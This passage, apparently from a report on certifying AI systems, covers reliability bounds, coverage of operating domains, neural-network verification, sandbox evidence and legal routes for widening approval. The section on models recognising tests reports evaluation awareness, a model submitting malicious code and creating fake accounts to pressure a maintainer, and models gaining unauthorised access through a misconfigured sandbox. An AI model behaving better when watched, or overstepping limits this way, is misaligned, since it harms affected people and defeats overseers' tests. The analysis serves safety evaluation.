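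Every statistical bound assumes that the tests resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini require this for any reliability estimate, and note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

A simple formula shows how quickly a bound can weaken. Let $t(c)$ be the share of testing that took place in condition $c$, such as dusk, and let $u(c)$ be that condition's share of actual use. If the system fails equally often in each condition during tests and in use, a clean record of $n$ trials gives

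$$\text{failure rate in use} \;\le\; \frac{3}{n} \times \max_c \frac{u(c)}{t(c)}.$$

Suppose the delivery vehicle drives three million kilometres without a serious failure, and 1% of that distance is at dusk. The first factor gives a limit of one failure per million kilometres. If the company then moves to evening deliveries and 30% of the driving is at dusk, the second factor is 30, and the limit rises to one failure per 33,000 kilometres. If the tests included no driving at dusk, $t(c)$ is zero and the record gives no limit.

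To use the formula, engineers need a list of every condition that affects failure, and they may leave out an important one, as they may when writing a domain definition. A record without failures is also weak evidence if the system can detect tests and behave differently during them, as some language models can.

### Covering the combinations

Coverage is the share of an operating domain that tests or data have exercised. To measure it, engineers usually divide each parameter into levels and count the combinations. Eight parameters with ten levels each make $10^8$ combinations. If a simulated run takes one minute, a thousand computers could try each combination once in about 69 days. With twelve parameters, they would need about 1,900 years.

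In its guidance, EASA asks developers to show that their test data cover the whole domain, but it does not explain how to measure coverage. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a method in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. Engineers combine related parameters, remove combinations that cannot occur or do not matter for safety, and then require at least one test in each remaining combination. They tried the method on VCAS, the system described earlier that advises pilots to climb or descend.

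| Stage | Combinations |
|---|---|
| All five parameters | 55,296,000 |
| Other aircraft in level flight, previous advice ignored | 192,000 |
| Irrelevant encounters removed | 76,416 |

The last stage uses the physics of flight. If the aircraft will be closest in $\tau$ seconds, and the pilot can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, the height difference can shrink by at most 53.3 feet a second. A conflict, defined as a height difference of 100 feet or less, is therefore possible only if the present difference is at most

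$$\min(1500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau) \text{ feet}.$$

Two aircraft 700 feet apart in height cannot come into conflict in the ten seconds left, so the method does not require testing that state. It also excludes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

Stefani and colleagues had 1.97 million records from earlier simulations. These covered 3.36% of the 192,000 combinations and 2.62% of the final 76,416. Low coverage was likely because nobody had designed the simulations for it, but the result shows that a large data set can leave most of a domain uncovered. The method also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

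The largest reduction, from 55 million to 192,000, came from narrowing the range of situations to be tested rather than from physical constraints. Full coverage of the final set would provide no evidence about encounters in which the other aircraft climbs or descends. It would also require testing only one of the nine possible previous pieces of advice, although the system uses the previous advice as an input. Leaving out aircraft that are moving apart is risky too, because a faulty network might tell a pilot who is safely climbing away to descend, and no required test would begin from that state.

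Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that a combination can be covered without the system being known to behave correctly in it. Each combination spans 30 feet of relative height, one second of time and 200 feet a minute of climb rate, and a single record anywhere in that range covers it. Bounding the failure rate at one in 1,000 within every combination would take 3,000 runs without a failure in each, or about 229 million in total.

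Test data should also represent conditions in realistic proportions. A chi-squared test is a standard way to check whether observed and expected counts differ by more than chance would explain. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) found the test unsuitable for large data sets. With two million records, it would reject data in which 50.2% of aircraft were climbing when the target was 50%, a difference of no practical importance. They prefer measures of the difference's size, but apply them to one parameter at a time. Data could therefore pass on height and climb rate separately while lacking the dangerous combinations of the two.

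### Proofs about collision-avoidance networks

A test checks one input, whereas formal verification can prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a stated region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) expresses the claim as

$$\text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}, \quad \psi(f(x)) \text{ holds},$$

where $f$ is the network, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of inputs and $\psi$ the required property of the output. The verification program searches for a counterexample, an input in $\mathcal{X}$ whose output lacks the property. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the claim.

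Suppose a tiny network receives a requested speed $x$ between 0 and 1, in units of 100 km/h, and computes

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 0.5).$$

Engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6, or 60 km/h. A quick method is to bound each term separately. The first lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so their difference is at most 1. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim, so the verifier splits the problem at $x = 0.5$. Below that point, the second term is zero and the output is $x$, which is at most 0.5. Above it, the output is $x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. The output therefore never exceeds 0.5, which proves the claim for every possible request.

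Each unit in a ReLU network either passes its value on or outputs zero, so a proof may have to treat the two cases separately. A network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of these cases, far too many to check one by one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, extended a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities so that it splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. They proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case, but in practice their program could ignore many of the units.

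They tested it on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units. One of the properties they proved, for 42 of the networks, is that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and approaching head-on. The set of inputs for this proof is narrow:

- The other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away.
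- It is within about 3.4° of straight ahead.
- Its heading is within about 2.4° of directly opposite.
- The aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the other's is at least 960.

The proof covers infinitely many combinations of these values, which no amount of testing could. But aircraft 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second would meet in less than a second. The property rules out an absurd report at that moment but doesn't show that the system gave useful advice before then. To prove that the aircraft stay apart, engineers also have to model how the aircraft move, as in the analyses of VCAS and HCAS described earlier.

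Verification tools have improved since 2017. Eleven teams entered the annual competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The benchmarks still include the ACAS Xu networks, alongside image classifiers and a vision transformer, whose architecture is similar to that of language models. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds with splitting, as in the speed example, and runs on graphics processors. The organisers still call neural-network verification an open problem.

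For images, the main difficulty is choosing what to prove. Verifiers usually start from one photograph and prove that the classifier's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. A proof for one picture of a pedestrian does not cover the same pedestrian one step to the left, because that step changes many pixels by a large amount. Engineers would prefer to prove that the network detects every pedestrian in the domain, but nobody can write down the set of all images that contain one. The National Academies add that existing methods do not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing.

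Even a correct proof may not apply exactly to the software on board. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and the order of operations can affect the rounding. Ladner and colleagues changed the competition's rules in 2026 because the old ones could accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's "counterexample" to it, if the counterexample was within the permitted rounding error. Engineers can reduce this problem by proving a property with a margin larger than any rounding error, as in the speed example, where the output stays 0.1 below the limit.

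### Proofs that depend on a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof from a network's outputs to their consequences. In this framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

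For the delivery vehicle, the world model might contain the braking equation, with friction of at least 0.3 and a reaction time of at most half a second. The specification might require the vehicle to stop before any stationary obstacle it can see. The verifier would then prove that the vehicle always drives slowly enough to do so.

The obvious objection is that the boundary problem has returned in another form. If the road is icy, friction is 0.1 and the proof does not apply. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point in 1993: a proof concerns a formal description of a product and its environment, and the real ones may differ. If the proof limits the probability of harm to $\delta$ whenever the model is valid, then overall

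$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \delta + \Pr(\text{the model is invalid}).$$

If a proof limits the risk of failure to $\delta = 10^{-9}$, but there is one chance in 1,000 that its model omits something important, the limit on the total risk is about one in 1,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that no model will be perfect, but they argue that a model need not be complete or exact as long as it is conservative about everything relevant to safety. It can allow for a range of possible behaviour and for uncertainty about which description of the world is right. It is also explicit, so experts can examine its assumptions and test them against data, which is much harder when assumptions are buried in a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help build such models.

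This reply is convincing where the science is well understood, though more cautious assumptions reduce what engineers can prove safe. If the delivery vehicle's model also allowed for ice, the highest speed that engineers could prove safe with a 30 m view would fall from about 43 km/h to 26 km/h. Engineers could keep the higher speed by having a monitor check for ice, but the guarantee would then depend on the monitor. A model of how people respond to a chatbot's medical advice would be far harder to build. If it allowed for every plausible response, engineers might not be able to prove any advice safe.

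### The undecidability argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that there is a mathematical limit to any such verification. They consider an AI capable of running any program, and a containment procedure that must determine whether a program will harm people before letting it run. Their argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a checker could examine any program, with any input, and always answer correctly whether running it would cause harm.
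2. Take any harmless calculation, and write a new program that runs the calculation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if the calculation eventually finishes. If the calculation runs for ever, the harmful step never comes.
4. By examining the new program, the checker would therefore reveal whether the calculation finishes.
5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

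The result rules out a checker that gives a correct yes-or-no answer for every program, but a certifier doesn't need one. It can use a checker that returns either "proved safe" or "not proved", and approve only the programs proved safe. The certifier will then reject some harmless programs but, if the checker is sound, will never approve a harmful one.

Developers can also write programs that are easy to check. The delivery vehicle's network performs a fixed number of calculations on each image, so it always finishes. A ReLU network has a finite number of patterns of active units, so a verifier can in principle answer any question of the kind Katz and colleagues asked, although it may take too long. If a proof fails, the developer can simplify the system and try again. This may not work for a useful system, but Turing's theorem does not rule it out.

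The argument matters more for an agent allowed to run any code it writes. No checker can correctly classify every program the agent could write as harmful or harmless. The deployer can restrict the agent to a simpler programming language, accept that the checker will block some useful code, or run the code in a sandbox that limits its effects and stops every program after ten minutes.

### Why retraining can void a certificate

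A proof about a network applies to its exact weights, and a test record applies to the version tested. Retraining usually changes many weights at once, so a developer who adds training images of a new kind of scooter may improve scooter detection and, without noticing, make the network worse at recognising wheelchairs. The insecure-code experiments showed that a narrow change to a language model can affect its behaviour on unrelated subjects.

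Yet learned systems often need retraining. The National Academies say developers must repeatedly collect data, retrain the model and adjust the rest of the system to keep up with new kinds of vehicle or disease. A certificate that covered only the original version might soon not apply to the version in use.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the same difficulty with repairs to ordinary software. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it could be than the old one. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the new version for a long time without a failure. A good record of earlier updates helps only a little. If 20 updates have all met the required standard, an observer with no other information should still give the next one a 1 in 22 chance, or about 4.5%, of falling short.

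Waymo's totals combine all its software releases, which is reasonable for measuring the overall effect of its service. But suppose one release covered 16 million miles without a death before being replaced. The 3/n rule would give an upper bound on its death rate of about 19 per 100 million miles, 17 times the national rate for human drivers. To claim a lower rate for that release, the company has to argue that it resembles earlier releases in the ways that matter for safety.

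Developers can sometimes reuse part of the old evidence. For a classifier that gives one answer per image,

$$\text{new error rate} \;\le\; \text{old error rate} + \Pr(\text{the two versions disagree}).$$

Running the old and new versions on recorded images measures how often they disagree, without paying anyone to label the images. If the versions agreed on all of three million independent images, the new error rate would exceed the old one by at most about one in a million, with 95% confidence. But retraining is meant to change some answers, so the versions will usually disagree on some images, and people would have to check those. The recordings also have to resemble future use, which is a problem if the new version steers differently, because its camera will then capture different images.

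For a network as small as those in ACAS Xu, engineers can rerun the verifier after every update. They can also base as much of the safety argument as possible on parts that retraining does not change. For example, a proof that the speed limiter holds the delivery vehicle to 10 km/h remains valid after retraining because it does not depend on the network's weights.

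## From sandbox results to a wider certified domain

A certificate covers only the conditions it names, and companies often want to add more. In rain, a separate limiter holds the delivery vehicle to 10 km/h. The vehicle's maker wants approval for ordinary driving in rain at up to 50 km/h, and the trips made under the limiter seem like a natural source of evidence.

Results from the speed-limited sandbox are weaker evidence than they look. While a camera's shutter is open for a hundredth of a second, the vehicle moves 3 cm at 10 km/h and 14 cm at 50 km/h, so nearby objects blur more at the higher speed. Braking from 50 km/h also takes 25 times the distance on the same surface. The limiter has kept the vehicle out of the situations the maker wants approved. Engineers can record the speeds the network requested, as in shadow mode, but they can't see what would have happened at those speeds.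 The maker therefore needs evidence from simulators, test rigs and supervised drives, and an argument that this evidence applies to wet streets at full speed.

### The parts of a sandbox and six assumptions

Singh and colleagues offer a framework for that argument. They describe a sandbox by eight components, $S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)$. For a simulated rain test of the delivery vehicle, these might be:

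| Component | In the rain test |
|---|---|
| System under test, $U$ | The version of the driving network that the maker wants approved |
| Environment, $E$ | Simulated streets, traffic and rain |
| Boundary, $B$ | No connection to a real vehicle or a public network |
| Controllable variables, $C$ | Rainfall, light, speed, positions of other road users |
| Monitoring, $M$ | Records of every image, command and collision |
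| Interventions, $I$ | Stopping and resetting a run |
| Evidence, $A$ | Scenario files, software versions, logs and reports |
| Residual risk, $R$ | Whatever may still go wrong, including a false conclusion about real streets |

Listing the system separately from its surroundings helps show which of them produced a good result. If the simulated drivers always brake for the delivery vehicle, their braking may explain why a run had no collisions.

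The results support a claim about real streets only under six kinds of assumption:

- **Fidelity:** the sandbox reproduces whatever matters for the claim. A claim about braking needs realistic tyre grip, and handsome graphics add nothing to it.
- **Coverage:** the scenarios include the conditions, faults and rare events that the vehicle will meet.
- **Observability:** the instruments record the states that matter. A log of collisions omits the cyclist whom the vehicle missed by 10 cm.
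- **Containment:** the boundary prevents or limits harm even if the system misbehaves or the sandbox itself fails.
- **Transfer:** there is a reason to expect the same behaviour outside, such as a comparison of simulated and real runs.
- **Governance:** somebody can audit the evidence and trace how it supports the safety case.

Singh and colleagues think the usual mistake is to leave an assumption unstated, because readers then supply the most favourable version of it.

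The governance assumption is often weak for advanced AI models. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators have mostly tested these models through external interfaces, without seeing the company's internal systems. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, but could not query the model involved.

### The weakest link

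To combine the evidence, Singh and colleagues grade it on 15 dimensions as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong. If $D$ is the claim about deployment, $\text{Rel}(D)$ is the set of dimensions whose failure would be enough to invalidate it. With $e(d)$ as the grade on dimension $d$, the evidence supports the claim at strength

$$E(D) = \min_{d \in \text{Rel}(D)} e(d).$$

A grade of "Unclear" counts as "Absent", so a claim can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it requires.

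One of their case studies concerns CARLA, a driving simulator. The claim is that driving software with a high success rate over a set of CARLA scenarios is ready for safe urban use within its operating domain. The sandbox consists of chosen maps, sensors and weather, with scripted traffic and fixed time steps. Engineers reset it after each scenario, measure successes and collisions, and repeat runs with different random starting values to estimate the uncertainty. The grades are:

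| Dimension | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | Strong | Engineers can script the scenarios, road users and weather |
| Reproducibility | Moderate | Engineers can record and replay runs, but changes to the software or scenery can alter the result |
| Fidelity | Moderate | Sensors and traffic are partly realistic, without calibration against field recordings |
| Timing | Weak | The simulator does not run in real time, so it cannot reveal missed deadlines |
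| Transfer to reality | Weak | No comparison with results from the field |

The claim requires fidelity, timing and transfer, so its support is Weak. The results show that the software handles the modelled scenarios in CARLA, but more successful runs would not strengthen the larger claim. Singh and colleagues write that only better evidence of transfer would strengthen it. By their own rule, however, the timing evidence would also have to improve, because it has the same grade as the transfer evidence.

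The verdict also depends on which dimensions count as necessary. Singh and colleagues rate the same evidence Strong for a narrower use, checking inside the simulator that a new software version hasn't become worse. They can do so only by treating reproducibility, which they graded Moderate, as unnecessary, although comparing two versions would seem to need exact reruns. To limit such discretion, they derive the necessary dimensions from safety standards where these exist. No such standard covers AI agents that use software tools, and they accept that their verdicts on these agents are more open to dispute.

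The rule is deliberately harsh. It gives no credit even when strong evidence partly makes up for weak evidence, but it guards against the common error of overlooking a weak grade when most are strong. In another case study, a water-treatment testbed with real pumps and controllers earned six Strong grades but gave only Weak support for using its attack detector at other plants, because the tests covered one plant and a fixed set of attacks.

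### What a simulator leaves out

Singh and colleagues also graded whole families of sandboxes, and none earned a Strong grade for fidelity or for transfer from simulation to reality. They assigned the grades themselves, without an independent panel, but the rain test illustrates the difficulty. If the simulator draws falling rain but no reflections, even a million clean runs would give no information about how the network handles a traffic light mirrored in a puddle.

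Engineers often handle uncertain quantities by varying them at random. They might train and test the network with tyre friction anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, so that it does not depend on one exact value. This can make the network more robust within that range, but wet leaves with a friction of 0.2 are outside it.

Timing errors are harder to notice because a simulator can pause its world until the network has finished its calculation, while real traffic keeps moving. If the on-board computer takes an extra 0.3 seconds in heavy traffic, a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 4 m further before it responds. Connecting the real computer to the simulated street will expose the delay, but it cannot correct errors in how the simulator models the tyres. For those, engineers have to brake a real vehicle on a wet track and compare its stopping distances with the simulated ones.

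Singh and colleagues also apply the weakest-link rule to such a chain, so the claim about the road can be no stronger than the weakest step from simulator to rig to road.

### When the system recognises the test

A language model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines "evaluation awareness" as the ability to distinguish testing from deployment and adapt one's behaviour, for instance by acting more safely. A model with that ability could pass every test and still behave badly once deployed.

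The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as intended.

An invented example shows how much this could distort the evidence. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, evaluators will see it misbehave in 0.4% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its real tasks, it will misbehave in 9% of those. A clean record would also be weak evidence. By the earlier rule for failure-free trials, 1,000 clean runs put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the overall failure rate, but if the model was unsuspecting in only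 40 of them, the upper limit for unsuspecting behaviour is about 7%.

The 96% figure, however, measures only whether the model considers that it might be in a test, not whether it acts on that possibility. Anthropic has tried to measure whether it does by having an investigator examine the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 audit transcripts scored high enough to link awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

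More realistic tests help somewhat. UK AISI built a simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility of a test substantially less often than in the open-source framework the simulation was based on. But when UK AISI found that two other Claude models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, it could not rule out that they had behaved differently because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

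Models also make the opposite mistake of treating real people as part of a test. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

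Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that excuses an attack this way in a test may do the same when deployed. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test.

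Sometimes the evaluators themselves are wrong about the sandbox. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet, so what Singh and colleagues call the containment assumption was false.

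Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement. An authority deciding whether to give such a model more freedom would need to know, since only an improvement from training would carry over outside the test. It also could not count on monitoring to settle the question later, because Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

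### Safe because its abilities are limited

A system can also have a good record because it is not yet able to do much damage. Anthropic argued in an August 2026 report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

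The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

The reason for the agreement matters when widening a domain, because evidence that safeguards work might carry over, at least in part, to a more capable model, while an argument from limited ability gets weaker with every improvement. Somebody has to notice when that argument no longer holds. A separate review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that the catastrophic risk from automating AI research was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

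### Legal routes beyond current approval

Several laws let a company operate or change a product beyond what an authority has approved. They differ in what a successful trial leads to.

| Route | Supervisor | Main limits | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle test permit, California | The state's motor vehicle department | A trained test driver on board or, under a separate permit, a link to a remote operator; $5 million of insurance or its equivalent | An application for a deployment permit |
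| Regulatory sandbox, EU AI Act, Articles 57 to 59 | A national authority | A plan agreed in advance, for a limited period | An exit report; the product still needs the usual assessment before sale |
| Real-world testing, EU AI Act, Article 60 | The national market surveillance authority | Six months, extendable by six; in general, participants' informed consent; reversible decisions | No approval; the usual assessment before sale |
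| Predetermined change control plan, US | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Only the listed changes, tested by the agreed method | No new application for changes that follow the plan |

California's permits progress from testing with a driver to testing without one to deployment. An applicant for deployment must state the vehicle's operating domain and certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside it. A company that later wants to add a type of road must apply to amend its permit. The state can also narrow a permit, as it did for Waymo on freeways.

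The EU's regulatory sandboxes are meant mainly for products that are not yet on sale. The supervising authority gives guidance and can suspend a test if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is exempt from administrative fines but remains liable for any damage. Authorities must take a good exit report into account when they later assess the product, which may speed up approval. Article 58 covers how the sandboxes operate, and Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data for certain public-interest projects under strict conditions.

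The Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to move the deadline to 2 August 2027. They also agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

Article 60 covers tests of certain high-risk systems outside a sandbox. For example, a company could test software that ranks job applicants if the market surveillance authority approves its plan and the employer can disregard the rankings. Article 60 would not cover the delivery vehicle, because the Act leaves cars largely to EU vehicle law.

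The FDA's predetermined change control plans, which US law has provided for since December 2022, are the closest thing to advance approval of a wider domain. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the original product. For software that looks for bleeding in head scans, the manufacturer might list two more brands of scanner, the number of labelled scans it will collect from each, and the minimum accuracy it will accept. If the updated software passes, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. The changes must stay within the intended use, so the manufacturer could not add a new disease this way.

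Such a plan suits a change that engineers can foresee and measure, but the manufacturer sets the tests before anyone knows how the changed system will fail. Average accuracy could pass the threshold while accuracy falls for a group of patients the test set hardly includes.

### Widening in small steps

Widening a domain gradually limits the harm a hidden fault can do before anyone finds it. Suppose the delivery company starts driving faster in rain, and an unknown fault causes one serious failure in every 1,000 trips. If each vehicle makes 20 trips a day, a trial with ten vehicles will have a failure about every five days, while a fleet of 1,000 would have about 20 on the first day. The company can halt a small trial after the first failure and return to 10 km/h. It also learns from each step what to measure in the next, such as whether spray from lorries blinds the camera.

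Small trials are much worse at finding rare faults than common ones. By the rule for failure-free trials, ten vehicles would need to run for 15 days without a failure to put an upper limit of about one in 1,000 on the failure rate, and for 41 years to put it at one in a million. Each new step also changes the conditions, so the company can't simply add together the failure-free trips from all the steps.

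The more basic objection is that a small change in conditions can produce a large change in behaviour. Let $p(x)$ be the failure rate in condition $x$. A step of size $\delta$ is safe to judge from the previous one if

$$p(x + \delta) \le p(x) + L\delta,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the failure rate can rise. The trials themselves do not reveal $L$ for conditions that nobody has tried.

For example, suppose the company extends its wet-road domain downwards from 10 °C, one degree at a time, and has no trouble as far as 1 °C. At 30 km/h, the vehicle stops in about 7 m on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5. At −1 °C, the water may be ice with a coefficient of 0.1, and the vehicle needs about 35 m. The company could not have detected this change from the results of the nine earlier steps.

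A small change to an agent's permissions can also be an abrupt step in risk. For example, letting an agent that already reads confidential files send emails makes leaks possible. Switching to a more capable model may be an abrupt step too, even if the permissions stay the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale", and that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model that recognised a monitored trial could behave well throughout it.

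An authority can reduce the danger by requiring tests well beyond each step before approving it. The delivery company might have to show how its vehicle brakes at −5 °C on a closed track before driving at 1 °C on public streets. This works because engineers know water freezes at 0 °C and can test on both sides of that temperature. But they don't have comparable knowledge of which new tool or increase in ability will change how an agent behaves.
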